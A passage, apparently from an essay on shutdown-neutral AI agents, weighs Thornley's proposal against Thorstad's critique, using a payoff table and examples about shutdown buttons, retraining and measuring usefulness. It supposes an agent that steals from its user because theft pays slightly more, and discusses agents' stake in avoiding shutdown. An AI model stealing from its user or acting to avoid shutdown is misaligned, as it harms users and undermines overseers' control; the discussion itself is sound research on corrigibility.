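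| Action | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing is a dollar better at each length, so a neutral agent steals, and its user loses $97 on average. With a larger sum in place of the $100, the agent could lose almost everything it might have earned. This loss does not depend on the agent choosing at random, so it would also affect agents in the real world.

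Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people don't like, and that this one at least lets them shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about not stealing. If that lowers the value of the theft from 2 to 0, working becomes better than stealing at each length, so the agent works. Designers would have to get POST right the first time, but they could correct the agent's other preferences as often as needed.

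This works well for theft, which people would want to train out of an agent anyway, but less well for behaviour whose only harm is that it gets the agent switched off. Suppose the fact-finder sends the staff an update every five minutes because this helps it slightly, and they get irritated and shut it down. An ordinary agent would learn to stop annoying them because it prefers to keep working. The neutral agent lacks that preference, so its trainers would have to correct each annoying habit separately.

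In Thorstad's grid, by contrast, people could press the delay button themselves. A neutral agent won't delay its own shutdown to earn a thousand coins, but it will collect them if people give it the time. People can therefore recover some of the lost performance by deciding how long the agent runs. If they want it to stop, they have to give up the coins for the shutdown button to work.

The existing experiments can't show how large the remaining loss is, because they score usefulness separately for each trajectory length. A better test would put neutral and ordinary agents in the same unfamiliar jobs, let their behaviour affect how soon people stop them, and compare everything they achieve. If the neutral agents fell far behind even when people were happy for them to continue, and retraining closed the gap only one habit at a time, Thorstad would be right about the loss of usefulness. Thornley's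 case for usefulness would be much stronger if a few rounds of retraining removed most of the gap. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure total performance in new environments, but their test will miss the kind of loss in Thornley's theft example unless people in those environments stop agents for behaving badly.
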